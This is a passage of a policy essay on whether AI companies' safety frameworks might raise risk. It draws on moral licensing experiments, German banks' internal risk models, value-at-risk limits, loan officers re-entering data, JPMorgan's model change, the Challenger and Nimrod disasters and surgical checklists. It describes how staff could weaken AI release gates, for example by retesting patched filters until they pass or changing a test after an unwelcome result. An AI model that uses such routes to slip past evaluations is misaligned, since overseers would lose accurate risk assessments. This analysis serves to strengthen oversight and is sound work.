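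### How far this carries over to AI companies

Framework tests are compulsory, which should weaken licensing, because doing only what the rules require shows little about a person's character. Compulsion may not remove the effect entirely, though, because researchers studying licensing have often set up the good deed too. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the strongest applicant was a Black woman, so participants had a reason to pick her whatever they thought about race. An engineer who must run a biology test can still take credit for running it unusually well.

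An experiment cited by Donnelly and colleagues found that good deeds requiring little sacrifice led to licensing, while those requiring more sacrifice led to further good behaviour. If this is right, the engineers who worked through weekends on Heron's filter would be less inclined to license themselves than an executive who signed the framework and heard that the filter was ready. Another cited study found licensing when people thought of a good deed as progress towards a goal, and continued good behaviour when they thought of it as a sign of commitment. A company that announces "we passed the gate" may therefore invite more licensing than one that treats the same result as a reason to keep testing. However, Donnelly and colleagues stress that nobody understands these conditions well, and each rests on very little evidence.

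Heron's staff report their test results to the Safety Advisory Group, and the same people may later hear the case for a wider release. Rotella and colleagues found licensing under similar conditions, when other people were observing the participants. They advise experimenters to keep the same observers throughout, because a new observer hasn't seen the good deed. A company worried about licensing could have people who don't know about a team's earlier safety work judge its next request.

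An audience can also make people careful, as Karnofsky found when his colleagues at Anthropic worried about explaining exemptions in a published report. This is compatible with licensing, because experiments on licensing compare observed people who have done a good deed with observed people who haven't. An audience could make both groups more cautious than they would be in private and still leave those who had done a good deed less cautious than the others.

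Observers may be too forgiving as well. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* describes research in which people condemned a hit-and-run or an affair less harshly if they knew that the person responsible had helped the homeless. Subordinates were also more tolerant of abusive supervisors who had previously acted morally. An advisory group could similarly accept a weak argument from a team with an excellent record. A good record is legitimate evidence about how reliable the team's tests are, but not about a danger that the team hasn't tested for.

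Most of these experiments involve small, quick choices by people acting alone, often about imaginary jobs or modest sums of money, whereas a launch takes weeks and many people can object. Licensing also requires that staff see the release as morally doubtful. An executive who believes that Heron will speed up medical research may regard a wide release as another good deed.

Licensing is therefore a weaker reason than risk compensation to expect frameworks to increase risk. The road studies show some people responding to safer equipment in real traffic, while the best evidence for licensing comes from a few small experiments. If licensing does affect AI companies, it is most likely to do so when a well-regarded team asks for something small but questionable, such as an exemption or a slightly wider release, from colleagues who have just seen the team do good safety work.

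### An experiment on release decisions

An AI company could test this by asking staff to decide how many customers should get access to a fictional model like Heron. It would first randomly assign each person one of two kinds of dossier and an hour of work.

| Group | Hour of work | Heron's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Checking an equipment inventory | Standard |
| Safer model | Checking an equipment inventory | Better filter from an outside supplier |
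| Safety work | Repairing safety tests for an unrelated model | Standard |
| Other good deed | Reviewing applications for a student hardship fund | Standard |

If the group with the better filter releases Heron more widely than the comparison group, its members are compensating for the lower danger, since they have done nothing to earn a moral licence. If the safety-work group releases Heron more widely, its members may feel that their work entitles them to take more risk, since nothing about Heron has changed.

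But repairing safety tests might also make people feel safer in general, as wearing a bicycle helmet seemed to do during tasks where it offered no protection. The hardship fund helps to separate this explanation from licensing, because it is a good deed unrelated to safety. If licensing is the cause, that group should also choose a wider release, since Rotella and colleagues found no sign that licensing is weaker when the good deed and the later act belong to different areas of life. A wider release after the safety work alone would point to a general feeling of safety instead.

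Any licensing in this experiment increases total expected harm, because the safety-work group's model is no safer than the comparison group's. Suppose the comparison group would give Heron to 100,000 customers. If the safety-work group chooses 120,000 with the same standard filter, expected harm rises by a fifth. If the better filter halves the risk per customer, the group with that filter could choose 150,000 and expected harm would still fall by a quarter.

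Participants should also estimate the chance of harm per customer and rate how responsible their decision would look to a colleague. Someone spending moral credit would release Heron more widely without rating it as safer or the decision as more responsible. Someone relying on a credential would rate the same decision as more responsible. To test whether an audience matters, half of each group could do the work and make the decision in front of the same three colleagues, while the other half did both anonymously.

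The company would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.51, the estimate for observed participants. It would need about 700 per group to detect an effect of 0.15, the figure from the many-laboratories replication. Several companies would probably have to run the experiment together, and a small trial that found no effect could not rule out licensing.

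## Whether formal risk models increased exposure in banking

Banks have taken risks under formal rules for decades, and they provide evidence from larger decisions than those in the licensing experiments. Since 2007, big banks have been able to use their own statistical models, called internal models, to estimate how risky their loans are. The estimate helps set how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Banks generally want to hold less of it, so they gain from a low estimate, much as Heron's makers gain if their advisers find that Heron is below High.

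### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

The international rules agreed in Basel in 1988 sorted assets into a few broad groups. A bank had to fund 8% of an ordinary company loan with capital, however risky the borrower was. Loans to riskier companies earned more interest but required no extra capital, so the rules gave banks a reason to prefer them.

Under the Basel II rules of 2007, a bank could instead estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to meet its obligations within a year. A formula turns this estimate into a capital requirement. Banks that choose the advanced version also estimate how much they would lose in a default, how much the borrower would owe at that point, and how long the loan will run.

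*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) calculates how much underestimating a borrower's default risk reduces the capital a bank must hold. The median borrower in its German data has an estimated default probability of 0.38%, which requires capital equal to 5.19% of an unsecured loan. If the true probability is 0.54%, the requirement should be 6.09%. On a loan of €10 million, the low estimate therefore lowers the requirement by €90,000. A small cut in the estimate lowers the requirement more when the estimate is already low.

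To use its own risk estimates, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, get the supervisor's approval, and check the model against actual defaults every year. On paper, these requirements are stricter than anything in the AI companies' frameworks. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors had to examine them one at a time.

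### Two estimates for the same borrower

Germany introduced the new system in stages, which allowed Behn and colleagues to compare estimates that affected capital with estimates that didn't. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 applied to use internal models. Over up to five years, each of these banks moved its loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. Meanwhile, it reported default probabilities for the loans it had not yet moved, although the capital requirements for those loans were fixed.

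Behn and colleagues compared different banks' estimates of the chance that the same firm would default within a year. Some banks had moved their loans to the firm to the new system, where capital depended on the estimate, and others had not. The estimates should have been about the same, but for the same firm in the same year they were 22% to 29% lower when capital depended on them. The result held after the researchers allowed for differences between banks.

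The averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012 show the same pattern across all their company loans.

| | Capital depended on the estimate | Capital was fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the years | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Losses recorded at default | 0.51% | 0.49% |

An earlier version of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), found a gap of 0.5 to 1 percentage points between estimated and actual default rates. It also found higher default rates on loans that banks made under the internal models. Where capital requirements did not depend on the estimates, the estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The same banks could therefore estimate risk reasonably well when a higher estimate did not require them to hold more capital.

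Supervisors had approved the best models first, and those models did better predict which firms would default. That should have made the estimates used to set capital requirements more accurate, so the order of approval is unlikely to explain the result.

Banks underestimated default risk most where doing so reduced their required capital the most. For the quarter of loans they rated safest, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. Honest mistakes would produce part of this gap, since the lowest estimates will include many that are too low by chance. But chance can't explain why banks with little spare capital gave lower estimates for the same firm than banks with plenty, or why the estimates were too low on average.

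Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more on the unsecured part of these loans, if the formula had used actual default rates. More than two thirds of the shortfall came from the loans rated safest.

### Whether the banks knew

The interest rates suggest that the banks thought the risk was higher than they reported. They charged more for loans in the model-based portfolios, even to the same firm in the same year. A bank that believed its own low estimate would have had little reason to do that.

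This evidence has limits. German banks don't report interest rates to the credit register, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayments and company accounts. They could do this for only 11,759 yearly observations. A bank might also charge more for other reasons, such as facing a weak competitor.

One innocent explanation is that firms borrow from whichever bank rates them most favorably. Even if each bank's model is right on average, a bank would then win most of its new business from firms it had overrated. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but think it fits poorly with the higher interest rates. Another possibility is that the approved models were too rigid, while loan officers could adjust interest rates as they learned more. If so, banks with more freedom should have done better. But under the advanced system, which gave banks more freedom, capital requirements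 were lower and losses higher, although the data were too limited to test this difference as thoroughly as the main result.

The estimates for existing loans did not fall noticeably when a portfolio moved to the new system, so the banks don't seem to have revised them down. The errors were in new lending. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated actual defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before. The fixed-capital loans showed no such change. Behn and colleagues suggest that staff may have left unfavourable impressions of a borrower out of the model's inputs, which supervisors would have found hard to detect. They stress that their study is not about outright fraud.

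Banks that adopted internal models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not. Within the adopting banks, loans in the model-based portfolios grew about 8% more than other loans. The low estimates therefore came with both less capital per loan and more loans, a worrying combination under Trammell's model.

But Behn and colleagues compared the reform with the older system, which had encouraged risky lending in its own way. They did not weigh the benefits of the extra credit against the danger to the banks, so their results don't show that Germany would have been better off without the reform. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), Behn, Haselmann and Vig conclude that simpler rules combined with strong capital standards would make the financial system more stable.

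### A limit that ignores the worst losses

A risk measure can also fail when everyone calculates it honestly. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a stated period. A bank with a one-day value at risk of €10 million at 99% expects to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred. Banks use the measure to limit what their traders may do.

Suppose a trader can take a position that gains 2 with a probability of 99.2% and loses 200 otherwise. On average it earns 0.38. The chance of a loss is 0.8%, so value at risk at the 99% level shows no loss. It would still show none if the trader made the position ten times as large, with a possible loss of 2,000, so a value-at-risk limit doesn't restrict the position's size.

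A strict value-at-risk limit may even push the trader towards the more dangerous choice, because it would allow the single large position but forbid splitting the same money among ten independent positions of the original size. Splitting the money earns her the same on average and almost eliminates the chance of losing 2,000. But it raises the chance of at least one loss to 7.7%, and the value at risk rises from zero to 182.

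The problem wouldn't show up quickly in the trader's record. If the trader holds the single position for one day at a time, they have about a 45% chance of going 100 days without a loss.

Multiplying the loss by its probability gives 1.6 for the original position and 16 for the large one, so a limit on expected losses would restrain the position's size. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro compared the two kinds of limit. They worked out what a rational investor would do if its final wealth were allowed only a small probability of falling below a floor.

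The investor in Basak and Shapiro's model protects itself against moderately bad outcomes but not the worst ones. In an invented example, a fund starts with 100 and must finish with at least 90 in 99% of cases. Without the rule, it would finish with 80 in a mild slump and 60 in the worst 1% of cases. With the rule, it buys enough protection to finish with 90 in the mild slump, and pays for it by accepting a little less in good times and perhaps 55 in the worst cases. It doesn't protect itself against a crash because that protection is the most expensive and the rule doesn't require it. In the model, as in this example, large losses are no more frequent than the rule permits, but they are bigger than they would have been without it.

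The rule can also encourage risk-taking before the final date. If markets have fallen and the fund is in danger of missing its floor, it may buy more shares than an unrestricted fund would, to try to get back to 90. Under a limit on expected losses, by contrast, the fund partly protects itself against the worst outcomes and never holds more shares than an unrestricted one.

These results depend on several assumptions. The limit must be strict enough to change what the investor does. The investor knows the odds, can trade continuously, and can buy protection against every outcome. The proof that expected losses grow in the worst cases also assumes a particular attitude to risk and a constant interest rate. Prices in the model move without sudden jumps. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added jumps in *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* and found that the investor protected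 itself more fully and the problem became less severe. But they also found that an investor who underestimates the jumps will break the limit.

Theorists also disagree about the effect on whole markets. Basak and Shapiro found that investors under such limits make share prices more volatile when markets fall. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, built on the same model and found that these investors tend to reduce volatility. None of this work measured what traders did, but it does prove that a limit on how often losses occur can make the largest ones worse, even when nobody cheats or misunderstands the measure.

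### Loan officers who try again

Staff who can't change a model may be able to change its inputs. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A computer scored each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using only facts such as age, income and debts. The system rejected any application that scored worse than a cut-off, and the loan officer could not overrule it. But the officer could change the facts entered and ask for a new score.

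Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans, whether or not borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked them against each other at least once a week. Its official records kept only the last score for each application. A rarely used system stored every scoring attempt, but most officers didn't know this.

On 4 May 2009, a loan officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The application failed because its score was 12 and the cut-off was 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then raised the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer changed them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

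The wider data show the same pattern as this striking case. In January 2009 the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' targets unchanged. Before the change, applications that first scored 14 received an average of 2.09 attempts, while those that first scored 15, just failing, received 3.23. Afterwards the jump moved to the new cut-off, with an average of 1.93 attempts at a score of 11 and 2.76 at 12.

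Some of the extra attempts must have corrected honest mistakes, but the higher default rates that followed suggest that not all of them did. Under the tighter cut-off, 10.1% of borrowers with a final score of 11 defaulted within a year if the officer had made more than two attempts, compared with 7.8% if the officer had made one or two. Under the old cut-off, the figures for a score of 14 were 12.2% and 7.1%. Berg and colleagues found no significant difference at scores away from the cut-off, where an officer had less to gain. Defaults were also more common when officers made their attempts quickly, or when they lowered the costs and debts recorded for a customer, which are easier to leave out than income is to invent.

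The published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) reports that manipulation was widespread and cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. The bank had lowered the risk it was willing to accept, and its staff partly undid that decision without its knowledge.

Loan officers' pay seems to matter a great deal. Agarwal and Ben-David (2013), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Those officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the likelihood of default rose by 28%. A risk model's cut-off gives such officers a target, but they probably would not work so hard to reach it if their pay did not depend on loan volume.

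### A new model at JPMorgan

In 2012 JPMorgan changed how it measured value at risk while its Chief Investment Office was exceeding its limit. The office invested the bank's spare deposits and held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out according to whether companies default. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed what happened in a 2013 report.

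In January 2012, the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank temporarily raised its own limit to $140 million. At the end of the month, it adopted a new value-at-risk model for the office, which one of the office's employees had developed. The office's value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the portfolio was as risky as before.

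Traders could then take larger positions, and the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion over the first quarter. It later lost at least $6.2 billion. JPMorgan's own review found errors in the new model, including a spreadsheet that divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. In May the bank returned to the old model and corrected the office's average first-quarter value at risk from $67 million to $129 million.

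The new model made the expansion easier, but the office might have expanded without it. The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and managers often responded by raising the limit or questioning the measure. Another measure projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion in a year, close to what the bank later lost, and a senior risk manager dismissed it as "garbage". People who ignored that projection might also have ignored an accurate value-at-risk figure.

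The JPMorgan case shows how a change of model can relax a limit without anyone openly deciding to take more risk. It can't show how often this happens, because the case is famous for trades that went wrong. Other banks have presumably replaced overcautious models without losing billions, and nobody investigates those changes.

### Banks with powerful risk managers

The best evidence that formal risk management reduces risk concerns the people in charge of it. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index from six facts about each group. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the group has one, whether that person is a senior executive, whether they are among the five best paid, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two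 are whether the board's risk committee includes an independent director with experience in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

The study measured extreme risk as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had smaller falls in 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year had lower extreme risk in the next.

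Cautious banks may both appoint strong risk managers and avoid dangerous investments, so the managers could get credit for caution that came from the bank's culture. The opposite bias is also possible, since a bank that plans to take large risks has more need of a strong risk manager, which would make risk managers look less useful than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared each year's risk with the previous year's index, so that a bank's response to a bad year could not be mistaken for its cause. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any difference in culture that stays constant. Neither step rules out the possibility that a bank became more cautious and then both cut its risks and promoted its risk officer. To address this, they used outside factors that should affect the index but not risk directly, and separately modeled how risk and controls influence each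 other over time. The results suggested that changing attitudes to risk could not fully explain the pattern.

Ellul and Yerramilli also looked at how banks responded to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it more than others. This makes it less likely that the results just reflect banks learning from bad experiences. But it suggests that a lasting culture explains part of the difference between banks, and they admit that it is very hard to separate culture from risk management. The simple correlation between the index and the next year's risk was not statistically significant, so the finding depends on adjusting properly for bank size and other differences.

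The index measures the power of a bank's risk managers more than its formal procedures. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all of them did by 2008, the year the crisis peaked. Across the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly records. Ellul and Yerramilli cite supporting evidence from a study of mortgage lenders, which found fewer defaults where risk managers earned a larger share of top executives' pay. An AI company would therefore learn little from knowing that it has someone with a title like Responsible Scaling Officer unless it also knew whether that person could win an argument with the head of product.

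### What made the difference

The banking studies' findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies cover different arrangements. Four features help predict whether a formal measure restrains risk.

| Feature | Where the measure failed | Where it worked better | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who computes it | People who gain from a low reading | Strong, independent risk managers | Mostly the developer's staff, with some outside assessors |
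| What a high reading costs | More capital, or a lost bonus | Nothing depends on the estimate | Costly safeguards or a delayed launch |
| What it omits | The size of the rarest losses | A limit on expected losses, in theory | Often the probability or severity of harm |
| Who can overrule it | Staff or managers who want to proceed | A risk officer with real power can object | The chief executive, usually with a board above |

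The strongest evidence is that banks' risk estimates are affected by the consequences of a high estimate. In Germany, the same banks estimated risk differently depending on whether the estimates affected how much capital they had to hold. This supports Anthropic's practice of meeting some of a threshold's requirements in advance, since a high evaluation result then has fewer consequences for the developer.

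Having someone independent do the calculation may help less than it appears. Behn and colleagues doubt that models designed by supervisors would have solved the German problem, because banks would have adapted their lending to the risks those models missed. AI companies could likewise shift their risk-taking to areas that an outside assessor's tests miss.

What a risk measure omits matters most when staff treat the measure as complete. An AI framework that checks only whether a model has crossed a threshold will treat a model just past it the same as one far past it, until the next threshold. A company could therefore meet every requirement while the worst possible outcome grew, as a trader could under a value-at-risk limit.

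The power to overrule can reduce risk, as when a risk officer stops a trade, or increase it, as when a manager replaces an inconvenient model. A change of method is especially suspect when it follows an unwelcome result, as at JPMorgan or in Anthropic's switch to a staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6. Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a test, but they could still report the old and new measures side by side for a year, so that readers can see how much of a drop in measured risk comes from the new method.

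### Where AI companies differ from banks

Banks can check their estimates against thousands of defaults. If a bank makes 50,000 loans and estimates a default probability of 1.8%, it should expect about 900 defaults in a year. If the true figure is 2.5%, it will see about 1,250. A recession can make many firms fail at once, so one bad year is weak evidence that the estimates were too low, but the German gap lasted through both a slump and a recovery.

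AI companies have too few severe harms for this kind of check. Even if a company made twelve releases a year, each with a 1% risk of disaster, it would take about 25 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. German supervisors had far better data and still missed the problem for years, partly because they could not see the interest rates, so a distorted assessment at an AI company could last much longer.

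The lack of data also makes deliberate underreporting less likely at AI companies. German banks seem to have priced loans using a more accurate view of their borrowers than the one they reported, but AI company staff may have no better estimate to hide. If their risk assessments are too low, wishful thinking is a more likely cause.

Underestimating a risk may do more damage at an AI company than at a bank. A bank that underestimates a firm's chance of default holds too little capital but doesn't make the default more likely, whereas an AI company that underestimates what a model can do may leave out the safeguard that would have prevented the harm.

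Gates also differ from bank capital rules because they usually give a yes-or-no answer, so the loan officers' cut-off is a closer comparison than the German formula. But a loan officer who wants to proceed tries again until an application passes, whereas an engineer who wants Heron to stay below High has a reason to stop testing early. Tests of safeguards are more like the loan officers' situation. If hired testers break Heron's filter, staff can patch the weakness and retest until the filter passes, and the final report may mention only the last round. A company that kept records of every round, as the European bank accidentally did, could check whether filters that needed many attempts later failed more often.

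As far as outsiders know, AI companies rarely pay a bonus for each model that passes a gate, so individual engineers should face less pressure than loan officers did. Staff who own shares still gain if a successful launch raises the company's value. Some also work there because they worry about the risks of AI, and few loan officers probably had a comparable reason to reject an application.

The German interest rates suggest a way to look for distorted risk ratings without waiting for a disaster. Besides giving a model an official risk rating, a company's staff implicitly estimate its danger when they decide how much insurance to buy, how tightly to restrict the model inside the company, or how much to pay outsiders for finding a jailbreak. If a company rates a model's cyber risk as very low but won't let its own engineers run the model on an ordinary network, a reviewer should ask which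 judgement staff believe.

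## Whether sign-offs and checklists weaken individual judgement in other safety-critical work

Even a powerful risk manager at a bank can stop a bad decision only after noticing that it is bad. Requiring formal approval can make noticing more or less likely. A person who has to sign for a decision has a reason to examine it closely, but when several people have to sign, each may assume that someone else has examined it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, where people feel less responsible for a task when others share it.

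Space agencies, air forces, hospitals and factories have used sign-offs and checklists for decades. The evidence from this work includes two thoroughly investigated disasters and several studies that counted errors, injuries or deaths.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986 after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, and all seven people aboard died. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas even to touch the seals. When seals came back burned from earlier flights, both organisations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

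They did this within a demanding approval process. Before each flight, engineers and managers had to defend their risk assessments in a series of Flight Readiness Reviews, which ended at NASA headquarters. The Presidential Commission traced what reviewers were told about the seals.

| Date of review | Damage on recent flights | How the review described it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1982 | One seal eroded by 0.053 inches | Not mentioned |
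| March 1984 | Erosion in two joints | "Acceptable" |
| September 1984 | Erosion in two joints, and the first soot behind a seal | "Allowable" |
| February 1985 | Gas past the seals of two joints, after the coldest launch so far | "Acceptable risk" |
| July 1985 | One seal eroded by 0.171 inches, and its backup eroded too | "Closed" |
| November 1985 | Erosion in one joint, and gas past the seals of two others | "Within previously accepted experience" |
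| December 1985 | Erosion in two joints, and gas past the seal of one | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

In March 1984, engineers calculated that gas could erode a seal by at most 0.090 inches. A seal with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still held in a laboratory test, and NASA treated the difference as a safety margin. In June 1985, inspectors found erosion of 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, which should have cast doubt on the calculation. But within about a week, the booster project's manager presented the problem to headquarters as solved. His solution was to test the joints for leaks at a higher pressure. A year earlier, a Thiokol engineer had concluded that higher test pressure might be causing some of the erosion by blowing holes in the putty that protected the seals.

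In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept a small departure from what they expected, nothing terrible happens, and they judge the next departure against the new standard. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that she relied mainly on documents from the time because she thought hindsight would distort what staff remembered.

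In Vaughan's account, each decision to fly made sense to the people who made it. After a flight with seal damage, the next flight often had none, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. A very bad result seemed too unusual to happen again. Once damage became common, its regularity suggested that the boosters were working as predicted. The shuttle's safe returns reinforced these judgements, although they were weak evidence. Even if every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of 24 successes in a row, the shuttle's record before the Challenger disaster.

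Following the rules added to staff's confidence, because they believed that completing every required step meant they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. Senior reviewers could have challenged them but depended on the project's own engineers for information and analysis. Each level based its assessment on the conclusions of the level below, so the reviews, in Vaughan's word, "ratified" the drift. NASA's internal safety office depended on the agency for money and authority and couldn't run its own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but visited infrequently. Safety staff generally heard about a problem only if engineers had already classified it as serious.

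### A waiver with several signatures

NASA's 1983 decision to waive a backup requirement for the space shuttle shows how people can rely on one another's approval. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the shuttle's boosters, had stopped counting the second seal in the booster joints as a dependable backup, so the shuttle needed a waiver to keep flying.

Glynn Lunney, a shuttle manager involved in approving the waiver, told the Presidential Commission that he had assumed there would still be two working seals most of the time. Michael Weeks, who gave the final approval at headquarters, said he signed because a committee had reviewed the boosters in 1980. That committee had first called the testing inadequate and asked for more, but it accepted the boosters after NASA replied that its existing and planned tests were enough. Weeks was therefore relying on an approval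 given more than two years before the finding that made the waiver necessary. The signatures gave the appearance of several layers of scrutiny, but in their explanations neither man mentioned a fresh look at whether one seal was enough.

### Missing information or accepted danger

The Presidential Commission put more weight on missing information when it explained the Challenger launch. The people who made the final decision didn't know about the recent seal damage or that Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. The engineers had warned the night before that cold could stiffen the rubber seals. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, describes how company executives and Marshall managers rejected their calls for a delay.

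Vaughan replies that everyone at the agency knew about the seals and their history but had come to see the risk as acceptable. The review records partly support each side. Headquarters received a detailed briefing on seal erosion in August 1985 and the shuttle kept flying, so information alone evidently wasn't enough to stop the flights. But in December, participants in the top review heard that the latest flight had no anomalies, nine days after participants in a lower review had heard that two of that flight's joints were damaged. Better communication might well have stopped the Challenger launch, but it probably would not have kept people from gradually accepting the risk over the preceding years.

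After the accident, NASA let engineers take part in every level of the reviews and began recording all anomalies. But its safety offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia was lost after a piece of insulating foam struck it. Foam had been falling off shuttles for years, and staff had come to accept that as well.

Like the JPMorgan losses, these accidents can't show how often formal reviews fail. Vaughan acknowledges that hindsight hides the mistakes NASA avoided, and notes that NASA always halted flights to fix clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct. The reviews seem to have handled obvious dangers well but ambiguous ones badly. That is discouraging for AI companies, because evaluation results are often ambiguous, as the scorched seals were and as Heron's scores of 56% and 61% are.

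### A safety case that assumed safety

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined how this had happened despite a formal safety case. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

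The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, calls the result "riddled with errors" and blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 that all played a crucial part in the fire. The fleet had therefore flown with all three flaws for about 17 years, and its good record had hidden them.

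People who already believe an aircraft is safe tend to look for documents that confirm it. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, says that at the ministry this led to long, obscure reports, little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only whether staff had followed the process. He calls this "paper safety" and wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", which would at least remind their writers to look for risks. For much the same reason, Buhl and colleagues ask people writing AI safety cases to start by assuming the system is unsafe.

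The Nimrod safety case may have done harm as well as failing to help. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes it as giving a false sense of security and diverting resources from managing the aircraft's safety. According to a summary of the review reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. A safety case could have saved the crew or given false reassurance, depending on whether its writers thought they might find a hazard.

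### Checklists in the operating room

Hospitals provide better data because they can track outcomes for thousands of patients. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient left the operating room. For example, they confirmed the patient's identity, checked whether the patient had received antibiotics, and discussed what might go wrong.

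Researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before their hospitals introduced a checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a serious complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Results at individual hospitals help explain why. At one of them, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist seems to have made staff there do something useful that they had often left undone. Another hospital was already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients, and this figure didn't change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings may have helped, or staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues couldn't rule out this second explanation, although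 results were no better when an observer was in the room. The study had no comparison hospitals, so they also couldn't fully rule out the effect of other changes over the same period.

Ontario then required hospitals across the province to use a surgical checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 109,341 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 106,360 treated after. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. A drop in deaths of almost half, as in the eight pilot hospitals, would have been unmistakable in a sample that large.

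Part of the difference may be that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve, since their death rate before the checklist was less than half that of the pilot hospitals. In the four pilot hospitals in rich countries, the fall in the death rate from 0.9% to 0.6% wasn't statistically significant either, though complications fell clearly.

The pilot hospitals had also agreed to take part. Each had a local project leader, support from management, training, and information about its own weaknesses. A hospital that adopts a checklist because the government requires it may have none of these, and its staff can tick every box without stopping to talk. Neither study measured how seriously teams took the conversation, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from box-ticking. Other hospitals have had mixed results too. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies,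 found that checklists did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery.

When Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards, it resembled a pilot hospital because many people there already wanted the policy to work. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require frameworks at companies that may be less enthusiastic, and the Ontario result is a reason to expect those frameworks to achieve less.

### When a second person checks

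Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before giving it to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse gives the answer and the second confirms it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a record of a completed check doesn't show which kind took place.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found that double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of a missed dose. But it also cites a systematic review by Koyama, Westbrook and colleagues that found insufficient evidence that two people make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the checks were independent.

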